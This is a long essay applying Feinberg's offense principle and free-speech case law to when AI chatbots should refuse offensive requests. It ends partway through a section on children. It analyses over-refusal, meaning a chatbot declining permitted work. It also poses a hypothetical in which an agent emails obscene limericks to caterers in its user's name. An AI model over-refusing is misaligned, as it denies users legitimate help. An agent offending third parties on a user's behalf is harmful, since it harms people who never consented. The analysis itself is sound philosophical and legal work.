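# The offense principle and chatbot refusals: should offensiveness, duration and ease of avoidance count?

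## Harm, offense and Feinberg's balancing test

The offense principle is a claim in political philosophy about when a society may restrict conduct that harms nobody. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg set it out in 1985 in *Offense to Others*, the second of his four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law. He held that preventing serious offense is a good reason to prohibit something, but that other considerations can outweigh it. Much depends on how long the offense lasts, how many people feel it, whether they could have avoided it and what the conduct is worth. His examples included public sex, pornography and Nazi marches. Users now ask AI chatbots for things that many people would find disgusting or insulting, and the companies that build the chatbots have to decide when they should refuse.

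A chatbot refuses when it declines all or part of a request because of policy, not because it lacks the ability. Failing to open a damaged file, for example, is not a refusal. The chatbot may decline the whole request, or it may partially comply by giving some of what the user wanted, such as a milder version or one with a notice ahead of it. Over-refusal is the mistake of declining a request that the system's own policy would allow.

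A user asks a chatbot for a crude joke about Catholicism, apparently just for himself. The joke won't injure or cheat anybody, but many Catholics and some other people would intensely dislike it if they read it. Is that a reason for the chatbot to decline? If so, should it matter that the joke is only two lines long, or that the user asked for it and can close the window?

### Harm and offense

Liberals usually start from harm. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society may use its power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. He meant this harm principle to leave speech very free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes his best-known example, in which a writer may claim in print that corn dealers starve the poor, but nobody may say so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, where the words could get the man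 killed. The printed claim may well lose the dealer money, but Mill still permits it. On this reading, society may restrict speech only when it directly invades somebody's rights. A crude joke about Catholicism is very different from inciting a mob, so if harm were the only ground for restriction, there would be little case for restricting the joke.

Mill held that preventing harm to others is the only purpose that justifies coercion. Feinberg kept a weaker version of this harm principle, in which preventing harm is always a good reason for a criminal law but there may be other good reasons.

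Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to a person's interests. He defined offense mostly by listing examples. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) reproduces the list from his first volume: unpleasant sensations, disgust, shock, irritation, embarrassment, shame and boredom. He admitted that these states have little in common except that they don't hurt and everybody dislikes them. Elsewhere he gave a narrower sense, in which a person takes offense when she suffers a disliked state of mind, attributes it to someone else's wrongful conduct and resents that person for it, so boredom alone would not count. His test mostly uses the broad sense.

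Feinberg thought that people have no interest as such in being free of offense, so offense sets back no interest and can't be a harm. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, calls this a peculiar stance on its face. It does seem odd, since most people would say they have an interest in not spending an hour disgusted. But Simpson, like the legal philosopher Douglas Husak, also distinguishes harm from offense in a way that doesn't depend on Feinberg's theory of interests. Offense has to be felt, whereas a person can suffer a harm without knowing about it, as when a bookkeeper secretly empties her pension fund.

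Liberals then split over whether the law should care about such feelings at all. Simpson's "Hard-nosed Liberals" regard offense as the ordinary friction of a diverse society, which the state has no business removing. His "Balancers" accept the friction too, but add that offense can cut into the freedom of the person who suffers it. Feinberg is the leading Balancer. (Simpson himself is wary of the whole enterprise, because he thinks that regulating offense breeds more of it.)

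Feinberg held that there is always a good reason for a criminal ban that meets two conditions: it would probably be effective in preventing serious offense to people other than the actor, and it is probably necessary for that purpose. A ban is necessary if no other means would work equally well without doing more harm to other values. Suppose a town wants to outlaw nudity everywhere because of bathers on its beach. The ban fails the first condition if the bathers would ignore it. It fails the second if screening off part of the beach would spare unwilling passers-by just as well while restricting the bathers less.

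A ban that meets both conditions has a good reason behind it, but other reasons can still outweigh that reason. Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* reason.

### The bus

Feinberg's argument for adding offense to harm rests mostly on a thought experiment. He asks the reader to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers do increasingly awful things nearby. He tells thirty-one stories in six groups, and the lecture slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech* (2023) quote them. In one, a man scrapes his fingernails across a slate and won't stop when asked. In others, picnickers eat their own vomit, mourners break open a coffin and hammer the corpse's face, somebody blows his nose on an American flag, and couples have sex. In another, two people hold a conversation so inane and loud that nobody near them can think about anything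 else.

Several of the stories closely resemble the crude joke. A young man wears a T-shirt with a cartoon of Christ on the cross and the caption "Hang in there, baby!" Another passenger carries a banner with an abusive caricature of the Pope, and Feinberg asks the reader to imagine herself as a loyal and pious Catholic.

Feinberg uses the stories to show readers what they already believe. Brubaker, a political scientist who reviewed the book in *Constitutional Commentary* in 1986, explains that Feinberg argued by "coherence", trying to show that anyone who denies a claim must give up another judgment she would hate to lose. Here the judgment is that somebody should be able to stop the mourners, or at least the picnickers. A reader who holds that judgment and agrees that these people haven't harmed her already accepts some ground for restriction besides harm.

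Feinberg argues that a liberal can accept the offense principle because offense works like a nuisance. Liberal societies have long regulated bad smells and piercing noises, which mostly harm no one, because they take over a person's attention and keep her from her own business. The passenger beside the picnickers can't read or prepare for her appointment because her attention is commandeered, in Feinberg's phrase, "from the outside". The state therefore isn't enforcing good taste when it weighs the picnickers' liberty to eat as they please against the passenger's liberty to use her own mind.

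This seems right as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the bus setting. Every one of Feinberg's stories takes place somewhere that the passenger "cannot reasonably be expected to leave", so he holds ease of avoidance at its worst value while varying the other factors. A reader whom the stories convince that some offensive acts warrant a ban has good evidence about offense she can't get away from, but much weaker evidence about offense she could avoid.

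### What goes on the scales

Feinberg took the structure of his test from private nuisance suits, in which one neighbor sues another over noise or smoke. The test weighs the seriousness of the offense against the reasonableness of the offending conduct. Commentators divide the factors differently (some count six, the MIT slides reduce them to four), but they broadly agree on what the test weighs.

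The first factor in seriousness is magnitude, which depends on how intense the offense is, how long it lasts and how many people would feel it. A stray obscenity on the radio is near the bottom. Brubaker reports that Feinberg called it a "mosquito bite", for children as well as adults. The man with the slate illustrates duration, since one scrape would make the passenger wince but forty minutes of it would ruin her day.

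The next factor is reasonable avoidability. The more easily people can escape an offense, the less it counts. *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002) gives the example of pornography in an adult cinema, which might appall many people, but they would have to make a special trip to see it.

Consent to exposure is different from avoidability. Feinberg called the consent standard "Volenti", after the legal maxim that a willing person suffers no wrong. Someone who walks into an adult cinema thinking it shows westerns can easily leave, so the offense is avoidable, but she never agreed to it. A regular customer did agree, so if he comes out disgusted, his disgust counts for little or nothing.

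Feinberg also discounted offense that only an unusually sensitive person would feel. He drew a parallel with food in an earlier lecture, *The Idea of the Obscene* (Feinberg, 1980). A man who finds boiled potatoes revolting will normally concede that they aren't really disgusting and that the problem is his own reaction. For similar reasons, the law shouldn't base its standards on the most easily offended person.

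Feinberg did not, however, discount offense for being unreasonable. If nearly everybody would predictably feel intense offense, and the conduct has hardly any value, then "prohibition seems reasonable even when the protected sensibilities are not". He reasoned that people can seldom explain why something disgusts them, and that when they can, they tend to appeal to convention, which he didn't think a proper basis for state action. His test therefore discounts offense that comes from a rare sensitivity but not offense that comes from a common prejudice.

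Cohen-Almagor (2020) says in *Taking Profound Offence Seriously* that a racist's offense at seeing a white woman and a Black man hold hands has no normative force, because its origins are morally deficient. Feinberg, by contrast, has to count the racist's feelings and rely on the couple's interests to outweigh them. Those interests usually will, since holding hands matters a good deal to the couple, but it is uncomfortable that their freedom then depends partly on how many racists there are and how strongly they feel.

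Feinberg weighs the offense against the conduct's importance to the actor and its value to everyone else. The more central the conduct is to the actor's way of life, the stronger his claim to continue it. Feinberg followed Mill in holding that free expression has social value of its own, so even a poor joke or a foolish opinion has something in its favor.

Avoidability concerns the audience's options, while alternative opportunities concern the actor's. If the actor can do the same thing at another time or place with less offense, a restriction burdens him less and is easier to justify. The amorous couple on the bus could wait until they get home. Feinberg also considered motive, and gave conduct that springs from spite or malice a weaker claim to protection than the same conduct without it. One of his passengers juggles a realistic toy grenade and leers purely to frighten people, and that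 purpose counts against him. The last factor is locality, which gives a lurid sign a stronger claim on a street of nightclubs, where such signs are usual, than opposite a primary school.

Feinberg gave no units for weighing these factors, and he didn't simply subtract everyone's displeasure from everyone's enjoyment. Simester and von Hirsch point out that his general presumption in favor of liberty can tilt the test against prohibition, so the case for a ban must be strong, not just slightly stronger than the case against it.

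The balancing test clearly goes against the man with the slate. His noise is intense and lasting, nobody can shut it out, and it is hard to see what he or anyone else gains from it. The T-shirt is a harder case. It could hurt a devout passenger, and it is directly in her line of vision for the whole journey. But she can look out of the window, the shirt expresses an attitude to religion, however flippantly, and the presumption favors the young man wearing it. On these factors, he should probably be allowed to wear it.

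Simester and von Hirsch worry mainly that the test could justify more bans as public tolerance shrinks. If enough people came to find begging sufficiently irritating, the test could support banning it, even though beggars have few other ways to live. The two reject preventing this with an absolute rule that the state could never ban an offensive act the actor has no other way of performing. Someone might have only one way of doing something trivial and grossly offensive, and the lack of an alternative shouldn't protect him. Alternatives matter in proportion to the importance of what the actor is trying to do. That seems correct, and it means that no single factor can safely serve as a rule by itself. Simester and von Hirsch's own remedy is to require that offensive conduct also be a wrong.

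### A book, a billboard and a march

Ease of avoidance decides most cases about books. Feinberg concluded that the state should never ban a book for being offensive, because the reader can close it. A reader who chose the book for pleasure consented to what is in it, and one who didn't know what was coming can stop after a paragraph or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to the French film *Baise-Moi*, which Australia in effect banned in 2002. People who don't want to see the film can very easily avoid it, however strong its content.

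Drivers and pedestrians see a billboard for the same film without choosing to, and some pass it every morning. The test therefore allows limits on sexually explicit advertising in public places while leaving the film unrestricted. The offense principle supports a stricter rule for the advertisement than for the film because what matters is how people encounter the material. That difference sounds backwards, and a harm principle would give no basis for it.

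Feinberg's hardest example was a real case. In March 1977 the National Socialist Party of America announced plans to assemble in front of the village hall in Skokie, a largely Jewish suburb of Chicago. Hundreds of residents were Holocaust survivors, and Cohen-Almagor writes that the party's leader, Frank Collin, picked Skokie for that reason. The party members planned to wear storm trooper uniforms with swastikas. American courts sided with the Nazis on free speech grounds.

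The planned march does badly on Feinberg's factors. The offense would have been extraordinarily intense, and much of the town would have felt it. The organizers seem to have wanted to frighten and insult a particular group of people. Feinberg saw no political content in the display that would give it social value, though the Illinois Supreme Court disagreed and treated the swastika as symbolic political speech. Feinberg concluded that the offense principle could justify stopping the march.

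Avoidability is the difficult part of the argument. In one sense the residents could have stayed at home. Cohen-Almagor thinks this gave the survivors an impossible choice between going out to face the swastika and drawing the curtains, still knowing that Nazis were parading through their town. But a survivor who stayed at home would be pained by knowing about the march, and Feinberg gave that kind of knowledge very little weight. The case for a ban is stronger for the people who would have met the march in person and could have avoided it only by staying out of their own town center. By the same reasoning, the party would be free to hold its meetings in private, or in a public place that others can easily avoid.

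### Profound offense and bare knowledge

The survivors' reaction is an example of what Feinberg called profound offense. An ordinary nuisance, such as a bad smell, has to reach the senses, and the person who suffers it thinks of herself as the victim. She objects to the smell because it is unpleasant, whereas an act that causes profound offense distresses her because she believes it is wrong. She can be offended without seeing or hearing the act, so looking away won't help. Feinberg's examples include a principled vegetarian who is in real pain because a meat eater lives in the same community. He used the term "bare knowledge" for knowing that something offensive exists or is happening without perceiving it.

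Profound offense threatens Feinberg's whole balancing test because it is intense, it can last for years, and nobody can avoid it. On a naive reading of the test, it should outweigh almost anything. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart had already argued that if distress at the mere thought of an act could justify banning it, people would have hardly any freedom, because they could do only what nobody seriously objects to.

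Feinberg replied with a dilemma for anyone who wants to punish unwitnessed, harmless conduct. If she wants protection from her own discomfort, the offense principle applies, but her discomfort counts for little against another person's liberty, since by her own account she was never objecting for the sake of her own comfort. If she wants the state to stop the act because it is wrong, she is appealing to legal moralism, the view that the state may prohibit immorality as such, even where no one suffers harm or offense. Liberals reject that view. Feinberg expected people's moral fervor to "seep out like air through a punctured inner tube" once they saw that the act violated nobody's rights.

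Brubaker doubts that the dilemma would persuade anyone who isn't already a liberal, and he has a point. A person who is horrified by the desecration of corpses, and is told that liberals by definition can't act on that horror, may well decide that the problem is liberalism. The dilemma also somewhat underrates the feeling itself, since a survivor's anguish is just as real when it rests on a moral belief.

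A stronger argument for Feinberg's conclusion is based on consistency. Many people find the mere existence of violent pornography deeply offensive. Many feel the same about fierce attacks on religion, and others about television shows by religious fundamentalists. If distress at merely knowing that something exists were enough to ban the first, it would be hard to explain why it wasn't enough to ban the other two. The distress may still be serious, but a rule that gave it full weight would silence nearly everyone about something.

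Feinberg allowed exceptions where profound offense becomes personal. A widow who learns that researchers are smashing her husband's face in an experiment has a complaint that a stranger doesn't, though she never saw it happen. He also allowed limits on obtrusive advertising, such as an imagined neon sign offering tickets to shows of cannibalism and incest. Cohen-Almagor would restrict speech for offense only where the offense is profound, and he looks for a direct attack on people's dignity that they can't avoid. He therefore focuses on the kind of offense that gave Feinberg the most trouble, but requires it to be about as hard to avoid as Feinberg did.

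### Punishment and refusal

Feinberg was writing about criminal law, whereas a chatbot's refusal punishes nobody. Punishment is more severe than a refusal, and Simester and von Hirsch stress that it also carries censure, meaning that it treats a person as having done wrong. Feinberg wanted lighter penalties for offense than for harm, but even a small fine censures the person who pays it. A user whose chatbot won't write a joke about Catholicism isn't fined, gets no criminal record, and can still write the joke himself.

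Feinberg designed his heavy presumption in favor of liberty for a state that can imprison people, so it may apply less strongly to chatbots. The individual factors in his balancing test depend much less on punishment. For example, how easily someone can avoid a joke doesn't depend on whether the person telling it could be fined.

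## Offensive speech and captive audiences in law

Feinberg's balancing test is a philosopher's proposal, not a legal rule, although he wrote about criminal law and took the test's structure from nuisance suits. Courts use parts of it, especially the question of whether people could have avoided the offense, but they haven't adopted the whole test, and several of the leading American cases are older than his book. In those cases, judges had to decide what "avoidable" meant for a particular jacket, cinema screen or telephone line.

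The American cases depend on the First Amendment to the Constitution, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Much of the argument in them concerns captive audiences, people who cannot reasonably escape a message where they are.

### Averting one's eyes

Paul Robert Cohen wore a jacket with "Fuck the Draft" written on it in a Los Angeles courthouse corridor. A California court convicted him of disturbing the peace by "offensive conduct" and gave him thirty days in jail. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that people in the corridor could protect themselves "simply by averting their eyes". He accepted that someone in a courthouse may have a better claim to be left alone than someone strolling through Central Park, but thought it nothing like the claim she has at home.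 There was also no evidence that anybody who was powerless to avoid the jacket had objected to it. (Cohen had taken it off and folded it over his arm when he went into a courtroom.)

Harlan's other arguments count against a balancing test like Feinberg's. He doubted that officials could sort offensive words from acceptable ones on principle, since "one man's vulgarity is another's lyric". Feinberg's test requires roughly that, because somebody has to judge how serious an offense is and how much the conduct is worth. Harlan also pointed out that people often choose words for their emotional force as much as for their ideas. Cohen could have worn a jacket saying that he opposed conscription, but it wouldn't have conveyed how he felt about it. For the same reason, a chatbot that offers a politer version of a rude protest slogan may leave out much of what the user wanted to express.

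Richard Erznoznik managed a drive-in cinema in Jacksonville, Florida, whose screen was visible from two streets and a church parking lot. The city charged him under an ordinance that banned drive-ins from showing bare breasts, buttocks or pubic areas on any screen visible from a public place. In *Erznoznik v. Jacksonville* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the ordinance down, mainly because passers-by could look away. Justice Lewis Powell noted that the ban was broad enough to cover a baby's buttocks or the nude body of a war victim. The ban also limited what willing viewers could see, because some drive-ins would stop showing such films rather than pay to block the view from the road. In one earlier case, blocking it was estimated to cost about $250,000.

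The Court left it almost entirely to passers-by to look away. Feinberg would probably have found the case harder to decide, because his test lets a town restrict an explicit billboard, and a drive-in screen facing a church parking lot isn't very different from one.

Powell recognized two situations in which the government may single out speech for being offensive: when the speaker intrudes on the privacy of the home, and when the audience is so captive that avoiding the speech is impractical. His example of captivity was a city bus. In a case the year before about advertisements on buses, several justices had observed that a passenger is significantly more captive than a person on the street. Feinberg set his thirty-one stories on a bus, one of the few public places where American judges already regarded people as captive.

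Powell also left room for a law against speakers who set out to shock an unwilling audience, which resembles Feinberg's factor of motive. Erznoznik had no such aim, since he wanted paying customers and had nothing to gain from upsetting people driving past.

### The home, the radio and the telephone

People have much more protection at home. Under a 1967 federal statute, anyone who received a sexual advertisement in the mail could have the Post Office order the sender never to write to them again. Complaints about such mail had risen from 50,000 to 250,000 a year. Mail-order businesses sued, and in *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the statute, holding that a mailer's right to communicate stops "at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee".

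Under the 1967 statute, the householder alone decided what was offensive. He could block even a dry goods catalog, and no official could overrule him. This is compatible with Feinberg's rule that unusual sensitivities count for little, because Feinberg's worry was that the most easily offended person would set the standard for everybody, and a squeamish householder restricted only his own mail. Similarly, a user who tells a chatbot never to swear at him isn't imposing his taste on anyone else, so there is no need to ask whether his taste is reasonable.

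Radio was harder, because a station can't leave one household out of a broadcast. At about 2 p.m. on October 30, 1973, a New York station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played "Filthy Words", a twelve-minute monologue in which the comedian George Carlin repeats the words that nobody may say on the air. The station had warned listeners just beforehand. A father who heard the monologue while driving with his young son complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting. The FCC ruled the broadcast indecent but imposed no formal sanction, saying only that it would keep the order in the station's license file. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling.

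Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, reasoned that broadcasts reach people in their homes, that children too young to read can hear them, and that a warning does little for anyone who tunes in halfway through. He rejected the argument that listeners could switch off, comparing it to telling the victim of an assault to "run away after the first blow".

This is a good objection to treating an easy exit as a complete answer to offense. Switching off limits how long the offense lasts, but the listener has already heard the first few words. It is convincing only for people who were taken by surprise, though. (The one listener Pacifica knew to have complained was in his car, so the point about the home didn't even apply to him.)

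Stevens kept the ruling narrow. He compared indecency to a nuisance, much as Feinberg would a few years later, and wrote that a nuisance may be "merely a right thing in the wrong place". He said the Court was not ruling on a two-way radio conversation between a cab driver and a dispatcher. Typing to a chatbot is much more like that conversation than like Carlin's broadcast.

Sable Communications sold recorded sexual messages by telephone, known as dial-a-porn. In 1988 Congress banned commercial messages of this kind for adults as well as children, whether they were obscene or merely indecent. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent messages. Justice Byron White wrote that callers aren't a captive audience because they have to take "affirmative steps" to hear the recording, whereas someone who turns on a radio can be surprised by an indecent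 message. The government argued that only a total ban would keep children from hearing the messages. White answered that the FCC had already settled on credit cards, access codes and scrambled messages for that purpose, and that there was no evidence children would get around them.

These cases are fairly consistent. Courts usually expect an adult who encounters offensive speech in the street to look away. They give householders and children more protection, and a person who asked for the speech has little reason to complain about hearing it. The user who asks a chatbot for a crude joke about Catholicism is much more like Sable's callers than like the father in the car. If anything, his choice is clearer, since he describes what he wants, whereas a caller hears whatever the company recorded.

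Asking for material doesn't always make it legal to send, however. In the same case the Court upheld the ban on *obscene* telephone messages, and it had earlier let Congress keep obscene material out of the mail even when the recipients were willing adults. Obscenity is a narrow legal category of sexual material that the First Amendment doesn't protect, so a crude joke about the Pope wouldn't qualify. Within that category consent makes no difference, whereas under Feinberg's Volenti standard it would nearly always be decisive.

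### A funeral and an age check

Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a Marine killed in Iraq, carrying signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". They believed God was punishing the United States for tolerating homosexuality. They followed police instructions and stood about 1,000 feet from the funeral for about thirty minutes. Snyder's father saw only the tops of the signs as he drove by, and learned what was on them from the television news that night. A jury awarded him $2.9 million in compensation and $8 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive part to $2.1 million.

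In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 8–1 to set the whole verdict aside. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the picketers' signs, however hurtful, addressed public issues in a public place. He noted that the Court had applied the captive audience doctrine "only sparingly" and declined to extend it to a man who could barely see the signs. He also wouldn't let the jury's finding that the picketing was "outrageous" settle the matter, because jurors might punish opinions they disliked.

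Feinberg's test might well have favored the father. His distress was severe and lasting, and experts testified that it had led to depression. Much of it came from learning about the signs afterward. Feinberg gave very little weight to offense that comes only from knowing about something, but he made an exception for personal cases, such as a widow who knows that researchers are mistreating her husband's body. A father burying his son seems to have at least as strong a claim to that exception. Justice Samuel Alito, the lone dissenter, pointed out that the church had almost limitless other ways to express its views, which is more or less Feinberg's standard of alternative opportunities.

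The dispute also involved an online post, which is more relevant to chatbots than the picketing. A few weeks after the funeral, a picketer denounced the Snyders on the church's website, and the father found the post by searching for his son's name. The Court declined to consider it, partly because material on the internet might raise different issues. *Snyder* therefore gives little guidance about people who come across offensive text about their own family online.

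Recent law on websites focuses mainly on visitors' ages. A 2023 Texas statute requires certain commercial sites to check that visitors are adults before showing them sexual material that is obscene for minors. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid proving their age, so the statute burdens their speech only incidentally. It therefore had to pass only "intermediate scrutiny", under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. He distinguished *Sable* because the federal law in that case denied adults access entirely.

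Justice Elena Kagan dissented. She thought that a law which impedes adults' access to protected speech because of its content should face strict scrutiny, a much tougher standard (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). FIRE, an American free speech group that also criticizes the ruling, reads it as covering only speech that a state may lawfully keep from minors. On that reading, a state could require an age check before a sexually explicit story but not before a joke about the Pope. AI companies' age-gated adult modes are a voluntary version of such a check.

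### Europe, Britain and Australia

Elsewhere, offense can justify much broader limits on speech. Richard Handyside published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a section on sex, and English courts convicted him under obscenity law. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights stated that freedom of expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", but it ruled against him. It allowed national authorities a "margin of appreciation", or room to judge what the protection of morals requires, and gave weight to the age of his readers.

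*Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994) is further from the American approach. An arts association in Innsbruck planned to show *Das Liebeskonzil*, a film that ridicules God, Christ and the Virgin Mary, to paying audiences aged seventeen and over. The Austrian authorities seized the film before the first public screening, and the European Court upheld the seizure. The majority accepted that nobody had to attend, but thought the association had advertised the film widely enough for the public to know what was in it and take offense.

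This comes very close to protecting people from the bare knowledge that a film is being shown. Few offenses are easier to avoid than a film that people must buy a ticket to see, and both Feinberg and Harlan would surely have allowed the screening. Three judges dissented, partly because the audience would have paid to get in and known what to expect.

Section 5 of Britain's Public Order Act 1986 made it an offense to use threatening, abusive or insulting words within the hearing or sight of someone likely to find them distressing. Parliament removed "insulting" from the offense in an amendment that took effect in 2014. The requirement that someone be within hearing or sight rules out most objections from people who are upset merely by knowing that the words were used.

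Section 18C of Australia's Racial Discrimination Act, added in 1995, makes it unlawful to do something because of a person's race or ethnic origin that is reasonably likely to "offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate" them. A breach is a civil wrong, not a crime, and judges have required something worse than a mere slight. A neighboring section exempts art, debate and fair comment made reasonably and in good faith. Section 18C covers only acts done "otherwise than in private", so it probably wouldn't cover a racist joke that one user reads on his own screen, but it might cover the same joke posted on a public page.

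### What a company may refuse

These rules limit governments. The First Amendment doesn't oblige a company to write anything, so a chatbot may decline a joke that no American legislature could ban. *AI + 1A* (Bartholdi, 2026), an advocacy paper, argues that the First Amendment also protects the refusal itself. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts, and treats the choice of training data and guardrails as editorial control. If that is correct, a state would find it very hard to force a chatbot to tell the joke.

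Having a legal right to refuse something doesn't give you a reason to refuse it. A bookshop may legally decline to stock any novel that includes a divorce, but its customers can still fairly call the policy silly.

The reach of large AI companies is one argument for holding them to something like the courts' reasoning. Harlan feared that a broad power over offensive speech would let a majority silence dissidents "simply as a matter of personal predilections". A large AI company could do something similar without meaning to, because one cautious rule applies in every conversation. Its reach matters more when users have few substitutes. If all the main chatbots decline the same requests, switching doesn't help, and a user may have no alternative but to write the piece himself.

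Predictability is another reason to ask who will see the output and whether they could avoid it. If a company asks those questions, a user can usually guess how it will treat his request, whereas he can learn very little from a rule against "offensive content". Harlan made much the same complaint about California's case against Cohen, calling it "inherently boundless" because it gave no way to tell one offensive word from another.

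The best reply appeals to editorial freedom. A publisher of children's books can turn down an obscene limerick without applying a balancing test, and an AI company may likewise want its product to have a certain manner. Courts distrust the government's taste partly because the government can jail people and nobody can easily opt out of its laws, whereas a dissatisfied user can try another chatbot. Competition might serve users better than a common standard would, since companies could offer both prim and vulgar assistants.

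The strength of this reply depends on how much choice users really have and on the product. Someone with a work or school account has to use whichever chatbot the institution bought. Editorial freedom is a strong argument for a homework helper with an obvious character, but a weaker one for a general assistant that its maker advertises for nearly any task.

A company can draw on court rulings about offensive speech without adopting the courts' distrust of official taste, because that distrust, like Feinberg's presumption in favor of liberty, is mostly a response to state power. But the difference between Sable's callers and Carlin's listeners is how they came to hear the speech, and that matters just as much when a company decides what to refuse.

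### Is chatbot output protected speech?

Whether a government could order chatbots to refuse offensive requests depends partly on whether their output counts as protected speech. American courts haven't settled this. A federal court in Florida was the first to face the question, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. She alleged that one of its chatbots had caused her fourteen-year-old son to kill himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway responded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls that ruling a mistake.

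The ruling was more limited than some headlines suggested. Despite its title, the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that the judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but declined, at that early stage, to hold that those words were protected.

Garcia argued that a chatbot's output isn't speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate. She cited a case about a talking cat named Blackie, in which the judges held that Blackie had no free speech rights because he wasn't a person. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes this precedent.

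EFF, a digital rights group, answered in a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology that output can reflect the choices of a chatbot's makers and users, and that users have a right to receive information. It warned that if output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. *The Listener's First Amendment* also begins with the user, and proposes that courts ask whether the output the user received carried meaning instead of whether the machine "spoke". That seems the better question for an offensive joke, because the user requested it and will understand it as a joke whether or not anything intended it as one. The article concedes that companies could use such a right to attack ordinary consumer protection laws.

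The parties settled before any court gave a final answer. Lyons argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) that the First Amendment protects many outputs, and in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026) that companies can still be liable for some of them. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2026 that courts had not yet given definitive guidance, and that a suit against OpenAI over a mass shooting at a university was still in its early stages.

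If courts agree with Lyons, a law requiring chatbots to refuse merely offensive jokes would face most of the objections that led the Supreme Court to overturn Cohen's conviction. If they instead decide that chatbot output isn't speech, legislatures would have far more room to require refusals. Neither ruling would by itself require a company to have its chatbot write such jokes.

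## Who is offended by a private conversation

A man alone at home asks a chatbot for a crude joke about Catholicism, reads the answer, laughs and closes the window. It is hard to say whom the joke has offended. That difficulty is the basis of the best argument against refusing requests because they are offensive:

1. Only the requester sees the answer.
2. The requester asked for it.
3. Offense that a person has chosen to risk doesn't count.
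4. So offense gives the chatbot no reason to refuse.

The argument works whether the man or the chatbot's maker counts as telling the joke. Feinberg's principle covers only offense to people other than the actor. If the chatbot is the man's tool, like a pen, he is the actor and nobody else is there to take offense. If the chatbot's maker is the actor, the man is the audience, but he consented, so the Volenti standard discounts any offense he feels.

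The argument seems right for this man. But its conclusion is that offense gives no reason at all to refuse, not just a weak one, so it applies only where all three premises are true. For many ordinary requests, at least one of them is false.

### When other people see or hear the answer

People share what chatbots write. The man might post his joke in a family group chat, where it upsets a devout aunt. But he chose to post it there, and the chatbot has far less information about his aunt than he does. If the possibility of sharing were enough to make a request public, hardly any request would be private, because almost any text could reach someone who hates it. Sharing matters more when the user says he plans to do it. If he asks for a joke to read out at his aunt's birthday dinner, the audience is clear from the request, and the chatbot has some reason to suggest a gentler joke.

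Other people can overhear a voice assistant. Suppose the man asks a smart speaker in a shared kitchen for the joke while his flatmate is making toast. She can walk out, but by then she has probably heard most of it, much like the father who heard Carlin's monologue in his car. The man could have told her the joke himself, and flatmates usually settle such things between themselves. Still, the speaker may not be able to detect who else is in the room. That is a reason for its maker to set a milder default for speech than for text, or to have the speaker offer to send the joke to the man's phone, but it isn't much of a reason to withhold the joke altogether.

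The premise fails most clearly for agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by sending email. A woman tells her agent to turn down thirty caterers who bid for her wedding and to "make it funny", and the agent sends each of them an obscene limerick. She can't consent for the caterers. They are in roughly the position of the householders in *Rowan*, who received sexual advertisements they hadn't asked for. (She would probably be horrified too, since the limericks went out under her name.)

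The same limerick would be fine in a chat window if she had asked for it there. So a company that cares about offense should pay at least as much attention to where the words will appear as to how rude they are.

### When the chatbot supplies the offensive part

Many requests don't specify anything offensive, so a user can get offensive material without having asked for it. For example, one user types "tell me a joke" and gets one about child abuse by priests. Another asks for a poem for her boss's sixtieth birthday and gets four verses about his prostate.

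A user who describes the joke he wants seems to have made a clearer choice than Sable's callers, who heard whatever the company had recorded. A user who makes a vague request has not, and he may even have chosen less than the callers did, because they at least knew they were phoning a sex line.

Refusing a vague request for a joke would be silly, though, because the chatbot knows thousands of clean ones, and any of them would give the user what he asked for. Offense is therefore a reason for the chatbot to choose a clean joke over a dirty one, and that reason disappears once the user says he wants something filthier.

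Some requests imply content that they don't mention. Someone who asks for a realistic scene from the trenches in 1916 should expect mud and mutilated bodies, and a chatbot that left them out would do the job badly. He wouldn't expect a rape scene, even though soldiers have committed rape in many wars. The sensible standard is what someone making the request would normally expect, and the chatbot can ask when that is unclear. Long role-plays need particular care because a user who agreed to light flirting at the start may find forty messages later that the chatbot has steered the story somewhere he never suggested.

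### Children and unpleasant surprises

Under the third premise, offense doesn't count if the person chose to risk it. The choice is real only if the person roughly understands what they are choosing and is competent to choose it.

Many users are children. In Britain, about eight in ten children use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. A public chatbot therefore can't assume that a user is an adult, and few people think a twelve-year-old should get pornography just because he asks for it.

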